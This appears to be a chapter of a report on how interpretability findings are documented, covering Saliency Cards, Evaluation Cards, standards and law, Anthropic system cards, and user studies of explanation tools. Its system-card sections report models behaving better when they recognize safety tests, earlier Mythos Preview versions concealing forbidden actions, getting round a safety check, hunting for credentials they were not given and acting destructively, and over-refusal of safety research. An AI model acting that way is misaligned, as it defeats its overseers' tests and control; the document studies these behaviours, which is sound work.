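Researchers have to choose a method before they can report a finding. *Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) provides a form for describing saliency methods, which produce attribution maps. The form covers ten attributes in three groups, derived from a review of 25 papers that introduced such methods and 33 evaluations.

| Group | Attribute | Question it answers | A user who needs to know |
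|---|---|---|---|
| Methodology | Determinism | Does the same input always give the same map? | A radiologist, for whom a small shift could change a diagnosis |
| Methodology | Hyperparameter dependence | How much does the map depend on settings the user chooses? | A hospital that relies on a vendor's default settings |
| Methodology | Model agnosticism | Does the method work without access to the model's internals? | A biologist who can reach a model only through a website |
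| Methodology | Computational efficiency | How much computation does a map take? | A researcher who needs maps for an entire dataset |
| Methodology | Semantic directness | Can people understand the scores without knowing the algorithm? | A consultant whose clients don't know machine learning |
| Sensitivity | Input sensitivity | Does the map respond to changes in the input that alter the output, and only to those? | A fairness researcher who changes a person's race or age in the data |
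| Sensitivity | Label sensitivity | Does the map change when the user asks about a different output? | A biologist comparing how an antibody binds to several targets |
| Sensitivity | Model sensitivity | Does the map change when the model changes in a way that matters? | A researcher comparing versions of a model during training |
| Perceptibility | Minimality | Does the map leave out unnecessary features? | A biologist reading long chains of amino acids |
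| Perceptibility | Perceptual correspondence | Does the picture give the right impression of the scores? | Anyone who might base a risky decision on a visual artefact |

The methodology attributes are descriptions. For the other five, the card lists the results of published tests and links to them.

Hyperparameter dependence shows how a card can prevent a mistake. A method called integrated gradients compares an input with a "baseline" input that is supposed to contain no information:

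score of pixel i = (value of pixel i − baseline value) × average gradient between baseline and input.

The gradient measures how strongly the output reacts to a small change in a pixel. Users commonly set the baseline to zero, which is black in an image. Every black pixel then gets a score of zero, whatever the model does with it. In an X-ray, black pixels can indicate a fracture, so the default setting would hide the evidence a radiologist most needs. With this warning on the card, she knows to choose another baseline or another method.

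To choose a method, a practitioner ranks the attributes by how much her task depends on them, then compares the cards on the top-ranked ones. A team that uses a model through an API, for example, needs a model-agnostic method, and it also needs an efficient one if it wants maps for a million conversations. None of the methods that Boggust and colleagues surveyed was both, because the model-agnostic ones must run the model many times for each map. The cards let the team discover this conflict before computing any maps.

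Boggust and colleagues interviewed nine people about the cards, including machine learning researchers, developers of saliency methods, a consultant, a computational biologist and a radiologist. All eight who had used saliency methods before had chosen them because they were popular in earlier work. With the cards, participants needed only a few minutes to pick a method that suited their priorities.

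The participants' priorities often conflicted. The biologist needed minimal maps because colleagues might otherwise have to examine hundreds of amino acids. A developer wanted less minimal maps to avoid overlooking a spurious correlation. In the published table of answers, eight of the ten attributes were essential to at least one participant and unimportant to another. A single ranking of saliency methods would therefore be wrong for many of these people, even if every score were accurate.

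The attributes also helped participants say what they wanted. One developer first asked for faithfulness in general, but after going through the list asked for label and model sensitivity. The developer did not care about input sensitivity, which researchers usually count as part of faithfulness.

This is evidence that people liked the cards and reasoned with them, but not that they chose better methods. Nobody checked how the chosen methods performed on the participants' own tasks, and four of the nine participants came from the researchers' professional network. The cards' usefulness also depends on the quality of the tests they list. The biologist doubted a common test of model sensitivity, which randomizes a layer of the model and passes a method if its map changes. If the layer was redundant, a good method's map should stay the same, so the method would fail.

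A saliency card documents a method, such as integrated gradients, so the card is the same whether an engineer applies the method to a chest X-ray or a refund request. It has no field for what a researcher found in a particular model, how large the effect was, or what to do about it. A method with an excellent card can still produce a false finding when someone applies it to the wrong data.

The two documents work well together, though, because the researcher can link to the card and use her own report to discuss the one or two weaknesses that affect her result. Similar cards would be useful for newer methods. In a card for circuit discovery, the entry on hyperparameter dependence could include Méloux and colleagues' finding that equally good search configurations produced almost entirely different circuits.

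### Evaluation Cards

The newest of these forms documents test scores. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, describe a public website that combines descriptions of benchmarks, records of test runs and basic facts about models. They based the form on a review of 52 papers and on interviews with people who run evaluations or use them in policy work. (The abstract mentions 10 interviews and 101,843 results, the main text 12 and 101,955. The second pair is probably correct, because the list of interviewees has 12 entries and the EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart*, a guide to the website, also gives 101,955 results for June 2026.)

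A claim like "GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH" leaves out which questions GPT-5 answered. Evaluation Cards replace the benchmark's name with a path of five levels. The last column applies the same path to the refund finding, using invented names.

| Level | Meaning | GPT-5's score | Refund finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH | Support assistant tests |
| Composite | A collection that reports several benchmarks together | Artificial Analysis | Release checks |
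| Benchmark | One test with its own data and scoring | MATH-500 | Refund test |
| Split | A part of that test | Advanced maths | English conversations, May 2026 |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy | Share of conversations with an unsupported statement |

An engineer who reads that unsupported statements "fell to 4%" can follow the path and see at the fourth level that nobody has tested the assistant in other languages.

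The website then calculates four signals, each of which answers a question that came up in the interviews.

| Signal | Question | Basis | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Could somebody else rerun the test? | Whether the report gives the temperature (how much randomness the model uses) and the maximum output length, plus the test software, plan and limits for agents | Ignores random seeds and hardware |
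| Completeness | How well does the documentation describe the benchmark? | The share of 28 fields with an entry | Measures documentation, not the quality of the test |
| Provenance | Who reported the score? | Whether the developer, an independent party or both did, plus known risks of the benchmark | Relies on what reporters declare about themselves |
| Comparability | Can a reader compare two scores directly? | Differences of more than 5% between setups or between reporters | Makes no allowance for chance |

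Readers can switch between two views of the same record. The research view lists the missing settings by name. The summary view, which is the default and is meant for policy readers, describes the same gap in a sentence: "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It also includes three short notes on each benchmark, covering what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and whom it is for. Every policy interviewee had asked for clear takeaways of this kind. One called the time saved "huge", but Reuel and colleagues have not yet systematically tested whether either view helps people interpret scores correctly.

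Interpretability researchers could copy this arrangement by producing the engineer's and the manager's versions of a finding from one record, so that they only have to correct a number once when it changes.

Reuel and colleagues also used the website to audit public reporting.

- Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric path, 96.5% lacked at least one of the minimal reproducibility fields.
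- The median benchmark had a completeness of 10.7%, which is equivalent to 3 of the 28 fields.
- Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark.

The last figure matters because independent reports often disagree. Where several organizations had published the same metric for the same model, 94 of 181 comparisons differed by more than the 5% threshold. GPT-5's score on MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% among three organizations. A company that saw only one of these scores would not have known that the others differed. Similarly, until a second team repeats an interpretability finding, readers can't tell whether another team would get a different result, so the report should say who has reproduced it or that nobody has.

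The other two figures depend partly on what the website's own sources contain. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a machine-written description in the database. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with such a description were 93% complete and the others 11%. The median of 10.7% is therefore typical of a benchmark without a description, and the benchmark's original paper may contain much more. A setting missing from the database may also appear in a report that nobody has entered. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the database is incomplete.

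The numbers also change quickly. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, the website's home page, covers a larger collection of 134,652 combinations, of which 78% leave at least one item of the setup undisclosed. The drop from 96.5% may come from better reporting, newly added sources or a changed definition. The coalition advises readers to cite the snapshot date with every figure, and the 96.5% figure dates from June 2026.

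An Evaluation Card could record a finding's test results before and after a fix, the settings, and who ran the test. The researcher would have to enter the modified assistant as a separate model, because the card has no place to describe a change inside a model, including its layer, direction and strength. It also has no field for how strong a causal claim the evidence supports. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out decisions made during the work, such as pilot runs, so an engineer could not learn from the card whether R was the first direction the researcher tried or the fiftieth, which affects how likely the result is to be due to chance.

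### Binding duties and voluntary guidance

Some organizations also have to consider formal standards and the law. The international standard closest to this subject is ISO/IEC TS 6254, on the explainability and interpretability of AI systems, published in September 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). It "provides guidance" on which methods suit which objectives throughout a system's life, according to its British catalogue entry, BSI's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability*. Companies don't have to follow the standard unless a contract or law requires it.

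The table of contents of ISO (2025) would make a good checklist for planning a report. The document distinguishes ten kinds of stakeholder, including developers, system integrators, auditors and the people a system makes decisions about. It treats the audience's expertise as a property of the explanation they need, and lists six forms of explanation: numeric, visual, textual, structured, example-based and interactive. It has separate clauses for each stage of a system's life, from inception to retirement, but no clause has a heading about how to write up a single finding. ISO charges 204 Swiss francs for the document, which probably limits its readership among engineers.

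The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is binding. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep up-to-date technical documentation that covers how they trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluation. They must also give companies that build the model into their own products enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations. A finding could go into either set of documentation. The refund finding, for instance, describes a limitation those companies would want to know about.

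The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a standard form for documenting a model. Providers who sign the code can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements. A researcher who contributes to this documentation should ask the company's lawyers which fields are compulsory. She should also keep the full report separate, because a legal document records what the company has to disclose, and an engineer may need quite different details.

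### Burden, uptake and automatic filling

Researchers usually have to fill in these forms themselves, which takes time. One expert who took part in the study of interactive model cards thought model cards were uninformative because they were so hard to write. Crisan and colleagues also observed that developers often leave out unintended uses and results for separate groups, the parts that distinguish a model card from an ordinary table of scores.

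Accounts conflict on how many people use such forms. Boggust and colleagues describe documentation for models and datasets as widely adopted. Reuel and colleagues write that manual documentation has not been widely adopted, but they also mention the "wide adoption" of model cards. Both can be true if many developers publish a card but few complete it. Neither paper counted cards, so they can't settle the question.

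The database behind Evaluation Cards has a field for whether a model or benchmark is still maintained or has been superseded. The field depends entirely on voluntary disclosure, and nobody had filled it in for any benchmark. The website was new, so this may change, but it suggests that people may also leave blank the entry in a report that tells readers when a finding will become obsolete.

Reuel and colleagues want to automate most of the documentation of benchmarks. In their system, a language model extracts each benchmark's description from its paper and online repositories, and a further step checks the facts. The gap between 93% and 11% completeness shows how much this can achieve. But the check only looks for false statements, so an accurate description that omits the benchmark's main weakness will pass.

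Software also makes mistakes when it matches names. The same model can appear as "gpt-4" in one source and "OpenAI GPT-4" in another. In samples of 200 names each, the matching was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. If these errors were independent, all three names would be right for only about 66% of results. The true share may be higher, because common names are probably easier to match than rare ones. Some apparent disagreements between reporters could be mismatches. In one example in the paper, one organization reports a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and another reports 61.8%, but Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the scores may be for different models.

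A team could reliably automate much of a report on a finding, because its software already has the information. A script can copy the model version, dataset, seed, counts and uncertainty interval from the experiment's log, and pick the examples at random. It can also mark the report as out of date whenever somebody retrains the model, so that field wouldn't be left empty. The researcher would then only need to write the claim, the recommended action and the main assumption, perhaps five sentences in all. A language model could draft those too, but it would have to guess at anything she hadn't written down, such as which rival explanations she had tried to rule out.

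## Interpretability results in developers' system cards

Developers also publish interpretability findings in system cards, the documents that describe their tests of a model at release. A system card covers both the evidence and the release decision, so a reader can look for a connection between them. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) was the company's first to include evaluations from mechanistic interpretability. As far as Anthropic knew, nobody had audited a leading model this way before its release.

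The audit focused on the possibility that models behave better when they recognize a safety test, which would make them look safer than they will be in use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that a scenario looked like a test, and models that write this rarely misbehave in the same run. Researchers can discard the runs in which the model mentions a test, but this misses runs in which its activations represent the scenario as a test and its text doesn't mention one.

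### Sonnet 4.5 with its recognition of tests suppressed

The researchers trained an SAE on one layer of the model and used it to compare the finished model with a copy saved during the later stage of training. On scenarios that tempt a model into misconduct, several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that had increased most. For one set of scenarios, which Anthropic calls honeypots, the researchers measured the features only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about tests can't explain the increase there.

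They then steered the model away from 14 directions that might represent a test. Ten were SAE features, and the other four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional".

| Test | Unmodified model mentioned a test | Misconduct, unmodified | Misconduct, one direction suppressed | Misconduct, older Claude Sonnet 4 |
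|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

Anthropic concludes that a portion of the improvement over earlier models comes from the model recognizing tests. That portion varies widely between tests. On the honeypots, suppressing the most effective direction reversed 8 or 9 of the roughly 11 percentage points by which Sonnet 4.5 had improved on Sonnet 4. On research sabotage, suppression reversed only a few points out of more than 40. A release manager needs both figures, because "a portion" could mean most of the improvement or hardly any of it.

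Anthropic also emphasizes that even the worst result was no worse than Sonnet 4's. With 100 prompts, the 95% intervals are about 4% to 16% for a 9% rate and 6% to 19% for an 11% rate, so the honeypots are too few to determine which model would do worse. The comparison is also harsh on Sonnet 4.5 because nobody suppressed the same directions in Sonnet 4, which might also have behaved worse without them. Steering both models would have given a fairer estimate of how much of the improvement is real.

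The strongest part of the experiment is its control, in which the researchers steered along ten random SAE features at the same strength. The model took no misaligned action on the honeypots, so a disturbance of that size is evidently not enough to cause misconduct. The control is a weaker match for the four directions from prompt pairs, because their strengths varied.

The feature labels are less well supported. Anthropic prints texts that activate each of the main features and the words that each one makes more likely, so readers can judge the labels. The most important feature is labelled "fake or suspicious content" and promotes the words "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". But many of the scenarios involve falsified records or hidden payments, so the feature might respond to the fraud in a story rather than to the story's artificiality. Suppressing it could then make the model worse at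 detecting wrongdoing, which would increase misconduct even if the model had not recognized the test. Anthropic acknowledges that its directions might mix recognition of tests with ethics, but considers this unlikely given the examples. Measuring the feature on authentic emails about fraud and on artificial scenarios without wrongdoing would directly test whether it responds to fraud or to artificiality.

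A table of the ten features that increased most on each test lets readers see which ones the researchers selected. The four features they discuss fill 10 of the 40 places for the four misconduct tests. Many of the others are features for formatting and computer code. Anthropic doesn't discuss a feature for sexual role-play, though it appears in three of the four lists, more often than two of the four chosen features. The selection may still be sensible, but without the table readers would have imagined a much cleaner pattern.

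The researchers also tested whether the features are related to misconduct when nobody steers the model. They collected 1,000 replies to the honeypots from the earlier snapshot, because the finished model mentioned tests too often for a useful comparison. Among replies that didn't mention a test, the features' activity predicted misconduct only slightly better than chance. Anthropic reports this weak result prominently, although the steering results would look much more impressive without it, and states that the features explain only a small part of the variation.

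### The same experiment in later cards

Anthropic repeated the experiment for Claude Opus 4.5 and then, in 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The 2026 results are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for each model. In the audits below, one language model invents scenarios and plays the other characters, and a grader scores the tested model's behaviour.

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
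|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2025 | February 2026 | April 2026 |
| Length of dedicated sections | About 26 pages | 11 pages | 32 pages |
| Version in the experiment | Final, plus an earlier snapshot | Final | An earlier version |
| Directions suppressed | 10 SAE features, 4 from prompt pairs | 4 from prompt pairs | 3 from prompt pairs |
| Control | Random SAE features | Neutral prompt pairs | Neutral prompt pairs |
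| Misconduct in the audits | Rose with several directions | Rose moderately with one direction | Rose moderately with all three |
| Compared with unmodified older models | No higher than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1 | Above Opus 4.5, below Sonnet 4.5 | Below Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |

The newer control, used for Opus 4.6, is better. The researchers derived control directions from pairs such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it, using the same procedure that produced the directions under test. A difference in effect between the two sets is therefore more likely to come from their meaning. The researchers also reported the steering strength, a tenth of the average size of the activations, which was roughly the most they could use without garbling the model's replies.

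Other details got worse. Anthropic describes the increases in the Opus 4.6 audits as "moderate" and "modest", so readers have to estimate the numbers from bar charts, though the charts do include 95% intervals. Both 2026 cards contain the same sentence about "the other" directions having little effect, even though the Mythos Preview text has already attributed moderate increases to all three directions. Developers who reuse text from an earlier card still have to check that each sentence fits the new results.

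In the later cards, suppression mainly made the models more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful operator instructions. In separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for crimes, Opus 4.6's misconduct stayed near zero whichever direction the researchers suppressed. They also found no sign that the model was hiding its ability on laboratory biology questions.

The blackmail result is reassuring only if the suppression worked. To check, the researchers used an activation oracle, Anthropic's earlier name for what became the natural language autoencoder, to describe the model's activations. Under suppression, Opus 4.6 almost stopped mentioning tests, but the descriptions still referred to a test in a fairly high share of transcripts. The experiment therefore can't show how the model would behave if it believed the scenario was real. Few causal experiments on language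 models include a check like this, and readers should look for one whenever a report says that steering had no effect.

Anthropic gives an alternative explanation for the increase in misuse. The model may recognize malicious requests partly by considering whether they are tests, and may do the same with real ones. If so, the ordinary test results are a fair guide to its behaviour in use. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, which have opposite implications for how far a company should trust its tests.

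When tested on a scenario that Anthropic researchers had published in December 2024, an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 sometimes referred to instructions that were in the published scenario but not in its prompt. The final model did this much less, but descriptions of its activations still mentioned the scenario's fictional company and, frequently, the month of publication. Test designers can act on this by not reusing scenarios that may have entered the training data.

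### One finding, three percentages

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also estimated how often the model recognized a test without saying so. Anthropic first removed audits whose instructions openly referred to evaluation. An activation verbalizer (a new name for the activation oracle) then described the activations just before each reply, and a grader searched the descriptions for references to testing.

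| What the researchers counted | Share with signs that the model recognized a test |
|---|---|
| Single replies | 7.6%, including those that mentioned a test; another 9.4% were unclear |
| Conversations, as the model sees them | 28.7%, unmentioned recognition only |
| Whole investigations, which can contain several conversations | More than half |

The card's key findings, near the front, include the figure "about 29% of transcripts". This matches the middle row, but many readers will take a transcript to be a whole investigation, for which the share is more than half. Some investigations end with a conversation that discusses the test openly, which may inflate that share. Anthropic considers the rate low enough that, together with its other evidence, it has a reasonably comprehensive picture of how the model behaves in unusual situations. That judgement is harder to assess when the summary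 doesn't define "transcript".

As a control, the researchers applied the verbalizer to 465 ordinary coding sessions. It found signs that the model recognized a test in 7 of about 2,700 replies (0.3%), so it doesn't report recognition indiscriminately. But coding sessions are much less dramatic than the audits, and Anthropic notes that false alarms may be more common when a real user's situation is serious. Real conversations about serious matters would be a more informative control.

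A probe for the same property agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. Both methods flagged the four conversations that the card prints as examples, so these are probably clearer and more convincing than most of the others.

### Comparing versions of a model

Sonnet 4.5's ranked lists of features were one way of finding out what training had changed. The researchers also used a second method, logit diff amplification, which exaggerates the difference between two models' predictions. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The method computes

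amplified score = new model's score + α × (new model's score − old model's score)

and chooses the next token from the amplified scores. If a word is twice as likely under the new model as under the old one, setting α to 1 doubles its weight again before the probabilities are rescaled. Amplifying the difference between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 made the model mention tests more often and earlier. It also made the model blunter, which Anthropic attributes to training against flattery. A developer could use this second result as a warning of where more of the same training might lead.

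The comparison for Opus 4.6 is about three pages long. The researchers inspected the features that had changed most between several snapshots and printed "some examples of the more notable and interpretable" ones. For instance, features for factual accuracy had increased on honesty tests, and features for science-fiction AIs had decreased on misconduct tests. Anthropic reports no particularly concerning patterns. Unlike the Sonnet 4.5 card, this one has no ranked lists, so a reader can't tell what the researchers considered and dismissed. They report that a feature for spiritual and metaphysical content increased on a broad range of tests, but don't explain why.

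For Mythos Preview, the researchers compared the finished model with the version before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They cut off transcripts just before a misaligned action and let both versions continue. Cheating on tasks and overeager behaviour had increased, while deception and destructive actions had decreased modestly. The researchers largely failed to explain these changes by features. A feature's effect on behaviour often changed during training, and the features with the strongest effects weren't clearly the ones whose activity had shifted. Searching the training data for key phrases worked better in some cases, because it turned up examples that rewarded closely related behaviour.

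This negative result weakens an earlier inference. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had argued that the "fake or suspicious content" feature became more active during training and that suppressing it increased misconduct, so its increase probably contributed to the model's better behaviour. The argument depends on the feature having a similar effect throughout training, which features in Mythos Preview often didn't. The two models differ, so the inference may still be correct for Sonnet 4.5, but developers who make such a claim should test the feature's effect in both the earlier and later versions of the model.

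### Features active during misconduct

Much of the interpretability section in the Mythos Preview system card covers incidents in which earlier versions took actions that users hadn't authorized. Each example shows a transcript excerpt, shaded more strongly where a feature was more active, beside a panel of other texts that activate the same feature. This display works well for a single case because the reader sees the evidence for the feature's label next to the claim that depends on it.

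The summary makes a stronger claim than the detailed analysis. It describes three episodes in which the model tried to conceal a forbidden action or get around a restriction, and concludes from the active features that these versions "were aware their actions were deceptive". The detailed section returns to one of these episodes, in which a safety check blocked the model and it looked for a way around the block. There, Anthropic writes that the features reflect circumventing a check, but not a belief that doing so was wrong, and the verbalizer's descriptions presented the second attempt as legitimate. The features were associated with the action, which is weaker evidence than the word "aware" suggests, and a manager who reads only the summary won't see this.

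The analysis also treats missing features inconsistently. In one episode, the model came across an answer it had been told not to look up. No concerning feature was active when it wrote the search that revealed the answer, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the discovery was accidental. In another, the verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader over about 10% of the transcript, but the researchers found no corresponding SAE feature and Anthropic suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned one. Both conclusions may be right, but a missing feature is weak evidence that a concept is absent until the researchers have shown that the SAE detects that concept in known cases.

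Some of the findings came with causal tests. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active while the model searched for credentials it hadn't been given. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model did the task by ordinary means. Amplifying it also made the search rarer, because the model refused more often. An engineer who ran only one of these tests would have concluded either that the feature promotes the search or that it inhibits it, depending on the test. Anthropic proposes that the feature represents both the risky action and disapproval of it. The ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all negative, which supports this explanation. But the three closest had a cosine similarity of only 0.13, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, so the explanation is less persuasive than the experiment.

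In another experiment, the researchers cut off coding sessions just before a destructive action and let the model continue while they steered it. Steering it toward calm, positive emotions made it deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering it toward frustration, paranoia or a careful personality had the opposite effect. The researchers saw the same pattern in unsteered sessions, where positive emotion directions were more active before destructive actions. Both the causal test and the observation of normal behaviour have 95% intervals. The result also suggests that engineers can act on this finding without access to activations, by having the model deliberate before it runs a command that can't be undone.

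### What Anthropic did with the results

| Model | Result | Response that Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Behaviour partly depends on recognizing tests | Recommended more realistic tests and routine white-box audits |
| Opus 4.6 | Suppression increases cooperation with misuse | None |
| Opus 4.6 | Legitimate safety research activates features for harm and deception, and the model refuses to help | Worked on the refusals, which fell from around 60% in the previous models to 14% |
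| Opus 4.6 | The model gives a wrong answer it memorized from a mislabelled training problem | None |
| Mythos Preview | Features flag suspicious training transcripts | Fixed some of the problems |
| Mythos Preview | Audit with recognition of tests suppressed, in a 24-hour review | Allowed internal use |

None of these results determined whether a model was released. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections it chooses mainly based on a model's dangerous capabilities. It withheld Mythos Preview from general release largely because the model could find and exploit security flaws. The interpretability sections don't state in advance what result would have delayed a release. Without such a threshold, it is hard to tell how useful the analysis was to the people who made the decision.

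The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview is the closest link between interpretability and a decision. Before the model could work as an agent on Anthropic's own systems, a team ran about a dozen quick assessments, including an audit with the model's recognition of tests suppressed. The team recommended going ahead, and internal use began on 24 February 2026. The most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use. Anthropic admits that the review missed it and gives several reasons, including too few long sessions. The card gives no separate result for the audit with suppression in that review, so outside readers cannot tell whether it added anything to the ordinary audit.

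The mislabelled training problem is the easiest finding in the table to act on. Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated that the area of a triangle was 24 and then wrote 48, with increasingly desperate comments. Training had given it a higher reward for 48 because the stored answer was wrong. An attribution graph traced the 48 to a feature that was already active while the model read the question. Somebody could correct the stored answer and search for similar errors. The case appears in the chapter on model welfare, which an engineer responsible for training data might never read.

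Monitoring during training led to similar finds. On about 1 in 1,000 of Opus 4.6's training transcripts, features for recognizing a test were active for a genuine reason. Some of these transcripts came from faulty exercises, such as one with an empty database and one with a false theorem. This practical use doesn't depend on what the model "believes", because a person can open the exercise and see that it is broken.

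For Mythos Preview, the researchers expanded this monitoring. They flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% of a reference set, had Claude group the flagged transcripts, and read the most worrying ones themselves. The card presents three cases "out of many more" but doesn't give the number of transcripts flagged or the share that turned out harmless. Those figures matter to anyone who wants to copy the method, because with 50 unrelated features and this threshold, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would trigger at least one flag.

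### What outsiders can check

Readers can check the wording, the arithmetic and some of the feature labels. They can also repeat much of the steering method on a model with public weights, because Anthropic prints many of the prompt pairs and describes how it set the steering strength. They can't check the results for Claude, since the weights, the SAEs and most of the scenarios are private. External organizations, including the UK AI Security Institute, tested these models' behaviour before release, but the cards don't say that anyone outside Anthropic replicated the interpretability experiments.

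Both 2026 cards also relied on activation descriptions before Anthropic had published how it trained the tool. A reader comparing the cards with the later research paper could easily mistake the tool's three names for three methods. Šekrst and Geld object that a description produced by the published method can identify an activation and still be wrong about it, and this objection also applies to the cards. Anthropic treats a concept as solid evidence only when it recurs, especially across several tokens, which protects against random errors but not against a mistake that the verbalizer makes consistently.

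Anthropic keeps a public list of corrections. The March revision of its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 records four rounds of changes, none to the interpretability results. Those results may have been right, or readers may have been unable to find an error.

The cards are also hard to compare. The researchers changed the directions, the scenarios and the version of the audit from one model to the next, so readers can't tell whether dependence on recognizing tests is growing. Anthropic had not applied the measure behind the 29% figure to any earlier model. If developers ran one fixed set of scenarios and directions on every new model, in addition to any improved ones, readers could see the trend.

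All three cards are Anthropic's, and the latest dates from April 2026, so they don't show what OpenAI or Google DeepMind do before a release, or what Anthropic has done since. Google's research paper on probes for Gemini describes a monitoring tool and isn't part of a release document, so it isn't directly comparable.

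## Testing whether a report leads to better decisions

A release manager can read an accurate system card and still make the wrong decision. To learn how often that happens, researchers have to give people a report and record their decisions. Few have done this with written interpretability findings. The closest available evidence comes from several studies of people or AI agents using interpretability tools on models with known faults.

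### Data scientists and planted faults

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a dataset, a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, and one of two tools. Six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input variable, so a person can inspect every curve. Five used SHAP to explain a more opaque model. The researchers built six problems into the task, all of kinds that data scientists had described in earlier interviews.

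| Problem | What the researchers did | Participants who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Changed the age of 10% of high earners to 38, the average | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave one type of employer three names, such as "Federal Employee" and "Federal Worker" | 1 |
| Redundant variables | Included education twice under different names | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Sorted weekly working hours into four wide bands | 3 |
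| Outdated data | Asked whether a model trained on data from 1994 would work today | 10 |
| Too little evidence | Asked how to improve the model after looking at 20 of its mistakes | 8 |

On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems. This average overstates how much the tools helped, because anyone can answer the question about 1994 from general knowledge. Participants noticed the four faults in the data only a quarter of the time (11 of 44 cases), even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. They still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the artificial peak at age 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

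Some faults are hard to see because of how SHAP scores are calculated. SHAP is based on Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the input variables. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that adding a copy of one variable can change every variable's share even if the predictions stay the same. Suppose two variables are tied at 4.5 points each. Under one common way of calculating the values, adding a copy of the second variable can change the scores to 4 for the first and 2.5 for each copy. A data scientist who reads only the ranking would conclude that the first variable matters most.

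In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw charts in which Kaur and colleagues had rearranged the variable names so that the least important variables appeared to be the most important. This group had less confidence in the model, but rated the explanations as reasonable and the model as ready for deployment just as highly as the others did. Across all groups, about two thirds gave the model a high rating for readiness. Fewer than 6% could accurately say what the scores in any type of chart meant, despite having a tutorial. More experienced people gave lower ratings for readiness, and GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users.

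These results are good evidence that people misread the tools, but not that the tools made their decisions worse, because no group worked without a tool. It is also unclear how many of the high ratings were mistakes. Nobody had told participants what the model was for or what the consequences of a bad prediction would be, and a model with a few odd data points can be good enough for some purposes.

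### Why trust is a poor measure of success

Many studies ask people whether they trust a model after reading an explanation. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) measured both trust and understanding in 818 people, most of them not experts in machine learning. Participants saw seven loan applications, a model's recommendation for each, and a chart from one of five tools (SHAP, LIME, ELI5, Anchors or Ceteris-Paribus profiles). The model was biased against women. On test data, it recommended loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

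People who understood the model better trusted it slightly less (a correlation of −0.28), apparently because they had noticed its bias. In a statistical analysis of the answers, each additional point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Each point of comprehension therefore lowered trust by about 0.63 points through perceived bias, and had hardly any effect on trust otherwise. A good explanation of a biased model should lower trust in this way.

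Kaufman and colleagues then ran three experiments, changing one thing at a time. The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. An effect of 0.2 is small and one of 0.5 is medium.

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed explicit values on a chart that had only implied them | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
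| Replaced the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Kept the biased model but used a more complicated display | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The last row is the strongest reason not to use trust as a measure of success. The model was exactly as biased as before, and participants understood it about equally well, but they trusted it more because extra charts made the bias less noticeable. A developer who tested reports with a trust questionnaire would have chosen the display that hid the bias. Participants also trusted the model much more, by 1.26 standard deviations, when they expected it to approve a loan for them or agreed that it should refuse one.

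Measuring readers' decisions on both sound and faulty models shows whether a report helps them tell the two apart, which average trust does not show. Suppose half the models are faulty. Readers of one report accept 70% of the sound models and 70% of the faulty ones, so they are right half the time, no better than chance. Readers of another accept 80% of the sound models and 20% of the faulty ones, so they are right 80% of the time. The first report leads readers to accept more models overall, 70% against 50%, but to make worse decisions.

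Asking people whether they understood a report is not a much better test. In the study of loans, perceived and actual comprehension had a correlation of only 0.33. The volunteers who rated Report Cards highly for clarity may have judged their own understanding just as poorly.

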